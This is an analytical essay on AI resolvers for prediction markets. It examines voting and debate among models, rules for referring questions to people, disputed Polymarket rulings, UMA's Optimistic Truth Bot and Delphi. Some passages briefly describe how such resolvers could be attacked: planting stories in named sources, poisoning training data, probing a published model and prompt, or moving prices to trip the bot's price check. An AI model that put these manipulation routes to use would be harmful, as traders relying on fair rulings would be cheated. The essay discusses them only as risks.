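Another question was whether the S&P 500 share index would exceed 6,699.99 between March 2025 and the end of the year. All ten sources were forecasts published in 2023 and 2024. The models correctly wrote that a forecast doesn't show what the index did, but they all answered No. The index had passed the threshold, and a table of daily values would have settled the question. Kota suggests sending such questions to a specialised data service instead of a general search engine.

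Kota's main example of a shared misreading is a question on whether the first budget reconciliation bill to become law would cut at least $800 billion from Medicaid, the American health programme for people on low incomes. According to the sources, the House bill would cut about $625 billion, and the Senate's version would add more than $200 billion to that. All three models identified that the total would probably pass the threshold, but they answered No because no source confirmed that a bill had become law.

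Kota attributes this error to the models' shared excessive caution. But the sources did not prove enactment, so a strict resolver should have answered that the evidence was insufficient rather than ruling Yes or No. Kota recommends giving models that option. It would probably have helped with the share index question, where the models could see that they had only forecasts. It might not have helped with the Glen Powell question, because a list of hosts without his name looks like an answer.

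Separate searches might also make errors less correlated. Bosse and colleagues used three Gemini agents that each did their own research. The two with identical prompts disagreed with each other on 70 questions, while the third, which had a different prompt, disagreed with each of them on about 100.

### Did debate spread errors?

Kota attributes the poor result after debate to "persuasive error propagation", in which one model's confident argument for a wrong answer leads another model to abandon a correct one. This surely happens sometimes, but it can't explain the result.

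The three models gave 3,567 answers between them and changed only 88 after reading one another's reasoning, 45 from right to wrong and 43 from wrong to right. The vote after debate got 81 fewer questions right than the majority vote in the other arm. The changed answers could account for at most 45 of those 81 questions, and only if every harmful change had altered the group's ruling and no helpful one had.

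The models in the debate arm were already less accurate than those in the independent arm before they debated. In the debate arm, all three gave the same answer in the first round on 1,002 questions, and 80.2% of those rulings were right. In the independent arm, they were unanimous on 978 questions and right on 88.3%. The debate arm therefore had 198 wrong unanimous rulings against 114, and this difference of 84 is slightly more than the total gap in errors between the arms. On the remaining questions, where the models' first answers differed, the debate arm made 86 errors and the independent arm 89.

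Reversing the 88 changes gives each model's first-round accuracy, which was 75% for the OpenAI model and 76% for the other two. These figures are between five and seven points below the same models' accuracy in the independent arm. Since all three models scored lower, the confusion over which OpenAI model Kota used can't explain the gap.

The prompts are a more likely cause. Kota describes the first round as identical to the independent arm, but the appendix gives different instructions for each. Models in the independent arm had to rule "based on the provided evidence", while those in the debate arm had to rule "based only on the evidence provided" and give detailed reasoning about the evidence and the criteria. A model that applies "only" strictly may answer No whenever the sources fall short of proof, as they did for the share index. That would explain why the models agreed more often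 but were right less often.

A small change in wording can have an effect this large. *PROOF* (2026) tested models on multiple-choice questions about facts and found that neutral changes to the instructions could lower accuracy by as much as 26.5 percentage points or raise it by as much as 14.8. Those were small open models, though, and Kota's two arms may also have differed in other ways. If the explanation is correct, the debate arm should have many more wrong No answers than the independent arm, but Kota does not report wrong Yes and wrong No answers separately. Rerunning the independent arm with the debate arm's first-round prompt would test the explanation.

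Kota also points out that debate did the most harm to the OpenAI model, whose errors overlapped least with the others'. It made 26 harmful changes and 16 helpful ones. If harmful and helpful changes were equally likely, a split at least that uneven would occur about one time in six, so this is weak evidence that debate does more harm to models whose errors are more independent.

The experiment was also a limited test of debate. The second-round prompt told models to change an answer only if they found evidence they had overlooked or a specific error in their own reasoning. This sensibly guarded against giving in to the majority, but it probably explains why the models changed so few answers.

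### Debate in other experiments

Other studies mostly find that debate adds little to a vote. In *Debate or Vote*, Choi, Zhu and Li (2025) had five copies of a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, answer questions from seven tests. A single copy averaged 72.1%, the best form of debate 73.8%, and a vote without debate 76.9%. The paper also proves that, under certain assumptions, a debater's belief in the right answer stays the same on average from round to round. The proof assumes that debaters only count their peers' answers, so it leaves out the possibility that a good argument might persuade debaters more than a bad one, which is the main reason to hold a debate.

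A model may also change its answer simply because someone asks again. In *Not All Flips Are Conformity*, Hao, Wu and colleagues (2026) took questions on which five copies of GPT-4o disagreed and asked each copy to reconsider without seeing the others' answers. The copies changed their answers 37% of the time. Across the full set of 4,900 questions, a vote after this private reconsideration was right 77.35% of the time. A vote after the copies had read one another's full reasoning was equally accurate but required 57% more text. Kota did not test private reconsideration, so some of the 88 changes might have happened without a debate.

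*Talk Isn't Always Cheap* (2025) found that debate between models lowered accuracy on a test of common-sense questions, even in groups with more strong models than weak ones. Debate can also have little effect on answers. In *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?* (Qian, 2026), models debating opinion questions often expressed disagreement, but their final choice matched their first in more than 90% of cases.

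The best results for debate come from forecasting. Schneider and Schramm (2025), in *The Wisdom of Deliberating AI Crowds*, had GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro forecast 202 Metaculus questions, read one another's reasoning and revise their forecasts. When all three had the same information, revising improved their log loss (a penalty for inaccurate probabilities) by about 4%. Groups of three copies of the same model did not improve.

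In *The Wisdom of Artificial Deliberative Crowds*, Barrera-Lemarchand, Sigman and Navajas (2026) found a similar benefit with three smaller models. The models discussed 44 events at the 2026 football World Cup, and their agreed forecasts were more accurate than the average of their separate ones. Discussion also helped with three other tasks, including spotting sabotage by an AI agent. However, the best single model beat the group on three of the four tasks, including the World Cup. The best model varied from task to task, so nobody could safely have chosen it beforehand.

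These gains may not carry over to resolution. A forecaster can improve by moving from 60% to 65%, but a resolver improves only by changing a wrong ruling to a right one, and discussing the same sources adds no new evidence. Debate seems more promising among resolvers that search separately, since one could share a page the others had missed. No published study appears to have tested this.

### Which questions to send to a person

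Kota found disagreement between models more useful as a warning than as a dispute to settle by vote. When the three independent models split two to one, the majority was right only 57.8% of the time, barely better than chance. When the models agreed, their confidence helped identify the more reliable rulings. Kota divided the questions at the median confidence of 0.91. Unanimous, high-confidence rulings were 97.9% right and covered 563 questions, or 47% of the set, while unanimous rulings with lower confidence were 75.4% right. High confidence made no difference on split questions.

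A platform could therefore let the models settle the unanimous, high-confidence questions and refer the rest to people. The cost of referral depends on how long a person takes per question, for which Bosse and colleagues' average of 13 minutes is a rough guide. The figures below apply Kota's results to 1,000 similar questions.

| Rule | Questions referred | Human hours | Wrong rulings nobody checks |
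|---|---|---|---|
| Refer nothing | 0 | 0 | 171 |
| Refer split votes | 177 | 38 | 96 |
| Refer split votes and low-confidence agreement | 526 | 114 | 10 |
| Refer everything | 1,000 | 217 | 0 |

Referring split votes to people takes about 31 minutes of human time for each AI error it exposes, compared with 53 minutes for referring cases where the resolvers agree with low confidence. But referring only split votes leaves 96 errors in place, far too many for a market that pays out money. The stricter rule, which refers both kinds of case, removes most of those errors and still saves nearly half the human time.

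The true cost is probably higher, because referred questions are likely to take longer than average. People also make mistakes. If they got 2% of the referred questions wrong, they would add about ten errors to the ten in the questions that nobody checks, for an overall accuracy of about 98%.

A better resolver might save more time than a better referral rule. The system that Bosse and colleagues built made about 49 errors per 1,000 questions without referring any to a person. That is roughly half as many errors as would remain with Kota's models after people had handled every split vote. The two sets of questions are very different, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that weak models and a single search are part of the reason Kota's method needs so much human review.

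Escalation also works best when platforms record disagreement before any debate. In Kota's debate arm, the models reached agreement on 58 questions after first disagreeing, but only 56.9% of those rulings were right. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *From Debate to Decision*, found that their models unanimously agreed on a wrong answer for 23.9% of the multiple-choice questions on which they had first disagreed. A system that checked only the final answers for disagreement would not have escalated any of these questions.

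### Choosing the cut-off

Kota chose the 0.91 cut-off and measured its accuracy on the same 1,189 questions. Because the cut-off is the median, it probably fits those questions only slightly better than it would fit new ones of the same kind. A different mix of questions or a different model is a bigger risk, since 0.91 from another model may not mean the same thing. The 97.9% figure is also uncertain because it rests on 12 errors. Sampling error alone gives a 95% interval of about 96.3% to 98.8%, and accounting for related questions in the set would widen it.

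A safer method is to set the cut-off on one group of questions with known answers and test it on another. *Trust or Escalate* (Jung, Brahman and Choi, 2024) presents a version for AI judges that compare other models' answers. The user picks a level of agreement with human judgement, and the method guarantees that level for the verdicts it issues by passing less certain cases to a stronger model or declining to judge them.

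Wang, Xie and colleagues used a related method, conformal prediction. For a Yes/No question, it would work roughly as follows.

1. Average the probabilities that the models give to each answer.
2. On questions with known answers, find a threshold that the right answer's average probability reaches at least 95% of the time.
3. On a new question, list every answer that reaches the threshold. If there is exactly one, accept it. Otherwise, refer the question to a person.

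The method guarantees that its list will include the right answer at least 95% of the time, not that 95% of the answers it accepts will be right. On the multiple-choice questions tested, the models agreed on a wrong answer in 586 cases. The method flagged 81.9% of these and would have accepted the remaining 106 or so. Simple confidence cut-offs caught about as many, but without the guarantee.

Such guarantees hold only if new questions resemble the old ones, which is hard to ensure when the news keeps changing. A platform that set its cut-off mostly on sports questions could badly underestimate its error rate on company questions. Kota's majority vote was right on 91% of sports questions but only 58% of company questions. The models disagreed on only 10 of the 50 company questions, but the vote got 21 wrong, so the models were unanimously wrong on at least 11.

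### Errors that no rule refers

A referral rule based on agreement and confidence will never catch the cases in which every model is confidently wrong. Kota's 563 accepted rulings included 12 such cases. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) found the same kind of error on hard science questions. All four models it tested, from two companies, were wrong on six of 46 questions. When models from the two companies chose the same wrong answer, both tended to be highly confident.

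The only way to find such errors is to check some rulings that look safe. Kota's models would settle 474 of every 1,000 questions alone. A random 5% of those is about 24 questions, which a person could check in five hours. At Kota's error rate, the checker would find one mistake in every two batches of that size. Random checks can show over time whether the error rate is rising, but they will miss nearly all the errors. A platform could catch more by concentrating on questions where a search is likely to miss the answer, such as those about entries in an obscure database. It would still need a separate random sample to estimate its overall error rate.

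## AI rulings on disputed questions

Spot checks of an AI resolver work only if the person checking can establish the right answer, but people sometimes disagree about how a question should resolve even when it is clear what happened.

The best-known example is the Polymarket question that depended on whether Volodymyr Zelensky's outfit at a NATO summit in June 2025 was a suit. Protos' *Polymarket suitgate* noted that the BBC called it a "black suit". The Defiant's *Polymarket Controversy Heats Up After the Zelenskyy Suit Market Resolves* quotes a trader who thought such coverage was more than enough for a "credible reporting consensus". But an identical market had resolved No in May, as Bankless pointed out, although Zelensky had worn a similar black outfit then.

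Polymarket Guide's *Market Resolution and Response* records three votes by UMA's token holders, in which Yes never received more than 7.3% of the voting power. The market resolved No on 8 July. The lopsided votes don't show that the word "suit" was clear, because large holders have more votes than small ones and all of them had the May ruling to follow.

### Disputes over facts, wording and timing

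Wording disputes like this one recur. In June 2026, traders disagreed over whether an interim agreement between the United States and Iran was the "permanent" end to hostilities that a $345 million market required (Dina, 2026, *Polymarket's $345 million Iran peace bet is stuck because nobody can agree*). *Polymarket Is Struggling With a $59 Million Bet About Itself* (Bloomberg, 2025) describes a dispute in another market over whether Polymarket's own American platform had gone "live" in 2025 when the company opened it to a small group of testers.

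In other disputes, people disagree about what happened. Andrew Hall, a political economist at Stanford, discusses Venezuela's 2024 presidential election in a16z crypto's *How AI judges can scale prediction markets*. The government declared Nicolás Maduro the winner, while the opposition and international observers alleged fraud. Better evidence about the vote count could show who won, but not whether a prediction market on the election should have followed official information or credible reporting.

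A market on when the 2025 US government shutdown would end ran into a timing problem. Hall explains that the market depended on the Office of Personnel Management's website, which showed the end of the shutdown a day after Donald Trump signed the funding bill, so traders who had correctly picked the day of the signing lost. A more common timing problem is that someone proposes an answer too early. By UMA's count, this causes most disputes, and a resolver can often deal with them by waiting.

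A set of disputed markets can therefore be easy or hard for an AI resolver, depending on the mix.

### How often models matched the final ruling

Wen and colleagues tested five models on 259 disputed Polymarket markets that had since resolved. Three times per market, each model searched for evidence and decided the outcome under Polymarket's rules. Its majority answer counted as a match if it agreed with the final resolution.

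| Model | Matched the final ruling | Same answer in all three runs | Mismatches repeated in all three runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 232 (89.6%) | 227 (87.6%) | 0 or more |
| Qwen Max | 231 (89.2%) | 249 (96.1%) | At least 18 of 28 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 228 (88.0%) | 248 (95.8%) | At least 20 of 31 |
| GPT-4o | 203 (78.4%) | 166 (64.1%) | 0 or more |
| GPT-4o, search version | 185 (71.4%) | 223 (86.1%) | At least 38 of 74 |

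The top three models are within four markets of each other, a gap too small to rank them. The search version of GPT-4o did worse than the ordinary one, which is odd for a task that depends on finding evidence. Wen and colleagues don't explain this.

The paper calls a model "very stable" on a market if all three runs gave the same answer, and "stable" if two did. The last column of the table, calculated from the paper's figures, shows why stability is a poor guide to accuracy. Qwen Max gave varying answers on only 10 markets but mismatched the ruling on 28, so it must have repeated at least 18 of those mismatches in every run. Rerunning a model reveals random variation in its answers, but a model that misreads a rule will probably misread it each time.

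The 89.6% is hard to interpret because two baselines are missing. Wen and colleagues don't report how often the first proposed answer matched the final one. The two may often match, because even a premature proposal can name the right winner, as the one on the NASCAR race did. If they matched in 85% of the markets, a program that repeated the first proposal would do nearly as well as DeepSeek. Wen and colleagues also don't report how many markets resolved No. They say that even the weakest model beat chance "by a wide margin", but if 72% of the markets resolved No, as in the Polymarket sample that Dai and colleagues used, a program that always answered No would beat that model.

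The paper also sorts the disputes by subject, such as sports (31.5%) and politics (20.4%), but not by what people were disputing, so its figures don't show whether DeepSeek did worse on some kinds of dispute than others. If, for example, 80% of the disputes were about timing and DeepSeek got all of those right, its 27 mismatches would all be among the other 52 markets, and it would have matched only 48% of them. If the mismatches were spread evenly, it would have matched about 90% of them.

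Many of the final rulings may not have come from a vote. Wen and colleagues describe a typical disputed market as having a proposal, a dispute, a second proposal and a resolution. Such a market never went to a vote of the token holders, because it was disputed only once. Nechepurenko (2026), in *Resolution Is Not Settlement, Part I*, counted 1,604 disputes in Polymarket's blockchain records and 1,477 replacement requests, which the system creates when it resets a question. A vote of "too early" can also lead to a reset, so these counts don't show how many disputes went to a vote. An AI ruling that matches an unchallenged second proposal is much weaker evidence that AI could replace the voters than one that matches the result of a vote.

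### Could the models have looked up the answer?

Wen and colleagues told the models to use only information from before UMA's decision. They describe no date filter, frozen archive or check of the pages the models read, so apparently only the prompt enforced the rule. All 259 markets had resolved by the time the models ran, and the outcomes were public. The earlier test of Google searches found that even searches with a date filter often return pages that reveal the answer.

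A strictly enforced cut-off would not fully solve the problem. By 7 July, the day before the suit market resolved, token holders had voted against Yes by more than 90% in earlier rounds. Polymarket Guide reports that Yes shares never traded above 20 cents in the final window. A model that found this information could have predicted the ruling without considering what counts as a suit. A better test would freeze the evidence before the first dispute and exclude market prices, voters' discussions and earlier votes.

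### When the answer key is itself in dispute

Even if the models had no access to the rulings, matching UMA's decisions would not make their answers right. A model that agreed with the BBC about Zelensky's outfit would have been counted as wrong because UMA ruled otherwise.

Even if only 13 of the 259 rulings (5%) were wrong, DeepSeek's true accuracy on Yes/No questions could be anywhere from 84.6% (if it had agreed with all 13) to 94.6% (if it had agreed with none). An independent panel's rulings could narrow this range.

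A panel might find no right answer to some wording disputes. *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (2026) discusses an American judge who consulted a language model on whether installing an in-ground trampoline counts as "landscaping" under an insurance policy. Asking the model assumes that there is one correct answer and that the model can supply it. Critics have mostly questioned whether the model can supply the answer, but in the dispute over Zelensky's outfit, it is at least as doubtful that a single correct answer exists.

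Hall suggests a different standard for AI judges: "The model doesn't have to be perfect; it has to be predictable." Under his proposal, a market would commit to a model and prompt when it opened, so that traders could take into account how that model tends to rule. This has some appeal for disputes over words like "suit", where a known convention may be more useful to traders than further debate about the word's meaning. It has less appeal when the model is predictably wrong about a fact.

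Fixing the prompt in advance would also conflict with how Polymarket works now. Nechepurenko found 1,549 clarifications that market creators had added to the rules, most of them after the market was set up but before anyone proposed an answer. An AI resolver would have to either ignore such clarifications or accept changes to its prompt after people had placed bets.

### Can a model foresee a dispute?

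In a second experiment, Wen and colleagues tested whether models could predict from a market's rules whether someone would dispute it. They mixed 549 disputed markets with 549 undisputed ones and showed four models only the rules and timestamps, along with twelve examples. Random guessing would score 50%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 57.0%, DeepSeek V3.1 54.1%, Qwen Max 47.3% and GPT-4o 40.0%. Wen and colleagues conclude that the clarity of the wording does not appear to be decisive, and that disputes arise mainly from outside events.

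The models' failure to predict disputes doesn't show that the text lacks information about them, because a model can fail to use information in the text. GPT-4o's result suggests that it did. It scored 40% on 1,098 markets, and guessing would almost never produce a score that low. GPT-4o predicted disputes in 46% of the undisputed markets but only 26% of the disputed ones, so reversing all its answers would have given 60%, the best score in the test. The rules or timestamps must therefore contain some information about disputes, although it could concern the market's subject rather than its clarity.

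Unclear wording also causes trouble only when something happens that it doesn't clearly cover. If Zelensky had worn nothing but fatigues that summer, the suit rule would have been just as vague, but probably nobody would have disputed the answer. Vague wording can therefore be necessary for many disputes and still be a poor predictor of them.

*What Prediction-Market Contracts Reveal at Launch* (Mahrous and Di Pietro, 2026) tested the role of wording more directly. Of 529,408 Polymarket markets with usable records, 1,634 had a dispute. The study compared each of these with up to four undisputed markets on the same topic, from the same quarter and with the same type of source. The odds of a dispute were 23% higher for each additional school grade of reading difficulty in the rules (95% interval 14% to 34%). In a separate analysis, the odds of a dispute were about five times as high for markets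 with no identifiable source as for those that used an automatic data feed.

Markets with a clause for an unusual case, such as a postponement, had 3.8 times the odds of a dispute. Mahrous and Di Pietro suggest that creators add these clauses when they expect trouble. Among markets with such clauses, those covering more cases had lower odds. The link between these clauses and disputes might help explain GPT-4o's backwards predictions, if the model rated carefully drafted markets as less likely to be disputed.

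These are correlations, and complicated events may need complicated rules. Mahrous and Di Pietro also could not predict individual disputes well. Their model, which used topic and other features as well as wording, gave the disputed market a higher risk score in 78% of random pairs of one disputed and one undisputed market. But disputes are so rare that even among the 5% of markets with the highest scores, only about 1.7% had one. A platform could use such a ranking to choose which rules a person should review before trading opens.

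### Reading the same rule in different words

A resolver is predictable only if it interprets a rule the same way when irrelevant details of the wording change. The three runs in the test by Wen and colleagues repeated the same task, so they can't show this.

In *Prompting from the bench*, Purushothama, Min and colleagues (2025) gave 15 models 138 short insurance disputes that depended on the ordinary meaning of a word. They phrased each question in nine ways, for example by replacing "yes or no" with "no or yes" or by asking whether the customer was *not* covered. All nine phrasings led to the same ruling in only 9 of the 2,070 combinations of model and dispute.

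That result understates how well the models would do in ordinary use, since some of the phrasings contain double negatives that confuse people too. GPT-4, the strongest model in the test, gave the same ruling on at least seven of the nine phrasings in 125 of the disputes. The models are also old, and none of them works through a problem before answering, as reasoning models do. The comparison with ordinary readers, about 30 of whom judged each dispute, is a more lasting contribution. Even with a cut-off fitted to the human answers, GPT-4 matched the majority only 83% of the time, while always ruling that the customer was covered would have matched it 61% of the time.

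Newer models can apply a clear rule very reliably. In *Silicon Formalism*, Posner and Saran (2026) gave GPT-5 a case that 61 American federal judges had considered in an earlier experiment. GPT-5 had to decide which state's law applied to a car accident, in versions that varied where the accident happened, which legal test the court used and which party was more sympathetic. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro chose the legally correct state every time, while the judges did so 52% of the time. But the experiment's designers had built a correct answer into each version, and Posner and Saran acknowledge that some judges may have been using discretion that the looser legal test allowed. The result is encouraging for questions with clear criteria, but it is weaker evidence that models can settle disputes over definitions, such as what counts as a suit.

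Resolution criteria usually combine several conditions, which is another source of inconsistency. In *Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters*, Liao, Nadeem and colleagues (2026) had six models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Haiku 5.5, judge 500 AI conversations against 57 rules from OpenAI's guidance for its own models. In one conversation, a chatbot recommended trying melatonin for a ten-year-old. Haiku 5.5 found that this broke a rule on regulated advice when given that rule alone, but found no violation when given all the rules together.

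The verdict on the whole list conflicted with the separate verdicts in roughly 10% to 30% of conversations when the list had two rules, and in 40% to 80% when it had all 57. Part of that increase comes from having more chances for error. If a model wrongly sees a violation 1% of the time, 57 separate readings will produce at least one false alarm in about 44% of conversations. Context also changed how the models read individual rules. Depending on the model, 65% to 79% of the rules showed a statistically significant shift, nearly always towards leniency.

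A resolver could make a similar mistake on the sanctions question by counting a name without applying the condition about executive orders. Judging each condition separately and combining the results in code might help. Liao and colleagues found that making models list their verdict on every rule in a single answer reduced inconsistency in three models but increased it in two, so that method is not a dependable substitute.

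No published study appears to have tested models on reworded versions of real resolution criteria. A platform could run this test before a market opens and also ask models to rule on hypothetical outcomes. For the suit market, it could have asked several models whether a dark jacket worn without a tie counted as a suit. If their answers had varied, the question's writer could have defined "suit" before anyone placed a bet.

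## AI resolvers in live use

Kalshi uses an internal agent called Harrison, which runs on Anthropic's Claude, to look for flaws in the wording of its contracts, according to The Paypers' *Kalshi develops AI agent to test prediction market contracts*. Kalshi's founders originally recruited debate graduates from Yale to scrutinise contracts. PYMNTS's *Kalshi Creates AI Agent to Smooth Prediction Market Contracts* describes one such flaw, in a contract that let traders bet on whether a Netflix executive would say "Warner Bros." on an earnings call in January 2026. The executive said "Warner Brothers", and Kalshi ruled No. Asking a model beforehand whether the full word counted might have exposed the flaw, but Kalshi does not appear to have published figures on how many flaws Harrison finds.

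Neither Kalshi nor Polymarket appears to let a language model rule on outcomes. Kalshi's staff still make the rulings, though the company checks outcomes in some weather markets against data from The Weather Company (Gil, 2026, *Kalshi Teams Up With the Weather Co*). Polymarket lists only UMA and an automatic price feed from Chainlink as resolvers. Staff resolve the markets on Polymarket US, the company's American platform, according to Polymarket's *What is an Oracle?*.

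AI resolvers in use elsewhere range from a bot that only publishes recommendations to a model whose output determines who gets paid at one venue.

### UMA's Optimistic Truth Bot

In March 2025 UMA began testing whether an AI agent, the Optimistic Truth Bot, could do the work of its proposers. UMA's *AI Is Helping Us Find the Truth. Here’s How* (2025) reports that a prototype about a year earlier was right only about 60% of the time, mainly because it could not reliably find current information. The article also describes how the newer bot handles a Polymarket question.

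1. The bot starts only after a person has proposed an answer.
2. A router classifies the question as being about prices, sports or something else. It sends price and sports questions to a program called Code-Runner and the rest to Perplexity, an AI search service. If the router is unsure, it uses both.
3. Code-Runner runs a short script that fetches the answer from a data provider, such as the exchange Binance for cryptocurrency prices. Perplexity searches the web and has to cite its sources, and a filter deletes any sentence without a link.
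4. An overseer checks the answer's format and dates, then compares it with Polymarket's current price. If the price implies at least 85% confidence in the opposite outcome, the overseer rejects the answer.
5. After a rejection, the overseer sends the router a reason, such as a missing citation or the wrong time zone, and the router tries again. After four failed rounds the bot answers "Too Early", waits five minutes and starts over.
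6. The bot posts its recommendation on X. It can be Yes, No, an even split or "Too Early".

The first version of the bot made a single request to Perplexity. It sometimes invented facts and did badly on prices and scores. UMA describes Code-Runner as the breakthrough because fetching the data directly was faster and avoided these errors. This supports using a data feed wherever one exists, but it is little evidence of how well a language model can interpret a rule.

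In this design, "Too Early" can mean either that the event has not happened yet or that the bot has failed four times, perhaps because Perplexity searched in the wrong place. Waiting is safer than answering No after an empty search, and on a live market the only harm may be a delay. But readers can't tell which meaning applies, and a separate answer for "could not find out" would fix that.

### Why the bot has several accuracy figures

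UMA's announcement of 3 June 2025 contains five accuracy figures for the bot.

| Accuracy | Questions counted |
|---|---|
| About 78% | All types of market, after the bot had processed more than 3,000 |
| "Upwards of 90%" | Not stated |
| 95% | Markets resolved Yes or No, leaving out even splits and "Too Early" |
| 99.3% | Sports and asset prices |
| 72% | "Mention markets", on how often someone says a given word, leaving out "Too Early" |

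The 90% figure appears only in the summary at the top and is probably a looser version of the 95%. Later that month, UMA repeated the 95%, describing it in the text as excluding "early or ambiguous cases" but in a caption as covering "specialized markets", which would be a different set of questions.

Even the first description can't be quite right. Suppose the bot was wrong on every market that the 95% leaves out. The share of markets included, s, would then be:

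0.95 × s = 0.78, so s = 0.82

At least 18% of the markets must therefore have been left out. But UMA also says that people dispute fewer than 2% of proposals, and voters can rule that a proposal came too early only if someone disputes it. The other 16% would have to be even splits, which is very unlikely.

More likely, UMA left out cases where the bot answered "Too Early", and in most of those cases a person's answer later stood. UMA nearly says this when it attributes the gap to the bot's caution. If so, the bot gave a definite answer at most 82% of the time, and 95% of those answers were right.

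The bot also relies on a person to decide when to answer. This is a difficult part of the proposer's job, and most disputes are about timing. UMA acknowledges this limitation and was considering using Polymarket's prices as the trigger instead.

### Relying on the market price

Checking answers against the market price can catch errors. If Binance returns a faulty figure or a sports league's data are garbled, the answer will conflict with what traders believe, and the overseer will stop it.

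But the check also makes the bot's accuracy hard to interpret. By the time someone proposes an answer, the event is usually over and the price is close to zero or a dollar. A program that only read the price might therefore do very well. UMA has not published the bot's accuracy without the check or the accuracy of the price alone, so outsiders can't tell how much of the 95% comes from the bot's research.

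The check is least helpful when traders are confidently wrong, which is when an independent resolver would be most valuable. The overseer then rejects every correct answer and can accept only a mistaken one. Suppose each attempt has a 5% chance of producing the mistaken answer, independently of the others. The chance that at least one of four attempts does so is:

1 − 0.95⁴ = 0.185

The price check would raise the bot's error rate on such a question from 5% to about 19%, and the bot would try again five minutes later. The 19% figure assumes that attempts are independent, but models tend to repeat their mistakes, so the true increase is probably smaller.

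A trader could also exploit the rule by pushing the price of the wrong outcome above 85 cents. This would be expensive in a busy market, because better-informed traders would sell at that price, but it might cost little in a thinly traded one. The trader would gain nothing from this while the bot only gives advice. If the bot could propose answers, a manipulator could delay a correct answer and occasionally get a false one proposed.

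Chainlink may run into the same problem. Its price feeds have settled more than $7 billion of trading in Polymarket's 5- and 15-minute cryptocurrency markets, according to Chainlink's *The DeFi Moment for Prediction Markets*. For questions that require judgement, such as those on geopolitical events, it is building a system that will combine several data providers, advanced AI models and order-book data, which show what traders are offering to pay. Chainlink says its approach often cuts payout times from an hour or two to less than five minutes. But if order-book data influence the ruling, traders' own bets will help determine which bets win.

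### Can the bot settle markets yet?

In July 2025 the bot could not propose answers on UMA's system or settle markets. It has probably remained an experiment since then. UMA does not appear to have announced any change, its November 2025 update on approved proposers doesn't mention the bot, and Polymarket's documentation doesn't mention any AI resolver. OpenZeppelin's *UMA OOReporter Audit* shows that the software connecting Polymarket's newer contracts to UMA still relies on proposals and disputes.

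Individual proposers may already use language models privately. UMA says an address needs at least five proposals in the previous six months and at least 95% accuracy to join the approved list. Both criteria concern only the address's record, so they would not exclude an AI agent. The Optimistic Truth Bot would be right at the 95% accuracy cut-off if UMA counted only its definite answers.

UMA's stated goal is a system in which "AI proposes and humans decide", though in practice people would decide only disputed cases. UMA's figures for the summer of 2025 imply that about 90 of every 10,000 human proposals were wrong. A bot with 95% accuracy would get 500 of every 10,000 wrong, so other users would have to catch more than five times as many errors to keep the final results as reliable. UMA lists as an open question how to motivate people to challenge AI proposals.

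### MiniBench

Metaculus has automated more of the process than UMA, but with much less at stake. Software both writes and resolves the questions in its MiniBench tournaments for AI forecasters, which each last two weeks, contain about 60 questions and offer $1,000 in prizes. Metaculus's main bot tournaments have 300 to 500 questions and $50,000 in prizes per season.

MiniBench is meant to let people who build forecasting bots test a change and see the results within two weeks instead of waiting for a season to end. Metaculus expects it to be "slightly noisier" because of the automation. The tournament's page, *MiniBench*, says the format sacrifices some question quality, specifically in length, diversity and quantity, but doesn't mention wrong resolutions.

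Metaculus does not appear to publish how many MiniBench questions it has annulled or re-resolved, so outsiders cannot check what "slightly" means. If the annulment rate matched the 9.2% in Metaculus's early 2026 tournament, five or six of the 60 questions in each round would be annulled. If the resolver made mistakes as often as the one built by Bosse and colleagues, about three of the 60 rulings would be wrong. Both figures are guesses, since MiniBench's questions may be much easier to settle. At the pace Bosse and colleagues recorded, a person could check a whole round in about 13 hours, which seems like little work for a series that produces roughly 1,500 questions a year.

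### Committing to a model in advance

Andrew Hall proposes giving an AI resolver full authority over a market's outcome. When the market opens, its creator would fix the exact model version, the prompt and the sources the model may consult, and record them on a blockchain. Anyone who disliked these choices could stay out. At resolution, the model would run and its answer would determine the payouts.

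Hall's essay for a16z crypto makes four arguments for this.

- **Manipulation:** Nobody can edit a finished model the way someone allegedly edited an online map that decided a market about territory in Ukraine.
- **Accuracy:** Models that can reason and search the web should be able to settle many markets correctly.
- **Transparency:** Traders can see the whole procedure before they bet, and nobody can change it afterwards.
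- **Neutrality:** A model has no money on the outcome, unlike some of UMA's voters.

Conflicts of interest also arise outside prediction markets. Hall compares UMA with the committees that rule on credit default swaps, contracts that pay out when a company or country defaults on its debts. Large market participants sit on these committees, and critics have accused the committees of secrecy and inconsistency.

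Hall concedes that a model can misread an article or invent a fact. Someone could plant a story in a source that the prompt names, especially a small outlet. They could also try to corrupt a model's training data long before the market opens, though Hall thinks this would be costly and might not work. If every creator chose a different model and prompt, traders would find markets harder to compare, and trading would be spread more thinly. Hall therefore recommends starting with low-stakes markets and moving towards a few well-tested combinations of model and prompt.

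Hall also wants people to decide what happens when a model gives an obviously wrong answer. This is hard to reconcile with a fixed procedure. If people can overrule the model, traders have to guess when that will happen, and if they can't, some traders will lose money because of an obvious error. A market could publish in advance a rule for when to overrule the model, but someone would have to interpret that rule.

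Even when the model is fixed in advance, the web pages it reads can still change, and publishing the model and prompt lets an attacker test attacks on them beforehand. AI companies also retire old versions of their models, which Hall doesn't discuss, so a market on an event several years away could outlast the model chosen to resolve it. A model that anyone can download avoids this problem, but it may be less capable than the best commercial ones.

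The publisher, a16z crypto, has a financial interest in the subject. It has invested in Gensyn, a company that now runs a market settled by AI, as The Block's *a16z crypto-backed Gensyn launches Delphi, an AI-settled information markets platform* (2026) reported. a16z crypto is part of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, and Hall works with the firm's research lab and advises technology companies. The page attributes the views to Hall rather than the firm.

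### Delphi

Gensyn launched that market, Delphi, in April 2026. Anyone can create a question on it, and Gensyn's *Building Delphi* says the company cannot rewrite a market after launch. Delphi is the closest of the systems described here to what Hall proposed.

FalconX's *Innovations in Prediction Markets* describes settlement on markets that use what Gensyn calls verifiable models. The creator looks up the data in the sources the market specifies, pastes it into a prompt and runs the model. The software produces a receipt that records the model, the full prompt and a digital fingerprint of the computation. Anyone can repeat the run on their own computer and check that it gives the same result.

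The receipt proves that the model received certain data and produced a certain answer but, as FalconX points out, not that the data were true. If a market depends on the temperature in Central Park and the creator pastes in the reading from LaGuardia Airport, the ruling could be wrong even if the model reasons perfectly and the receipt is valid.

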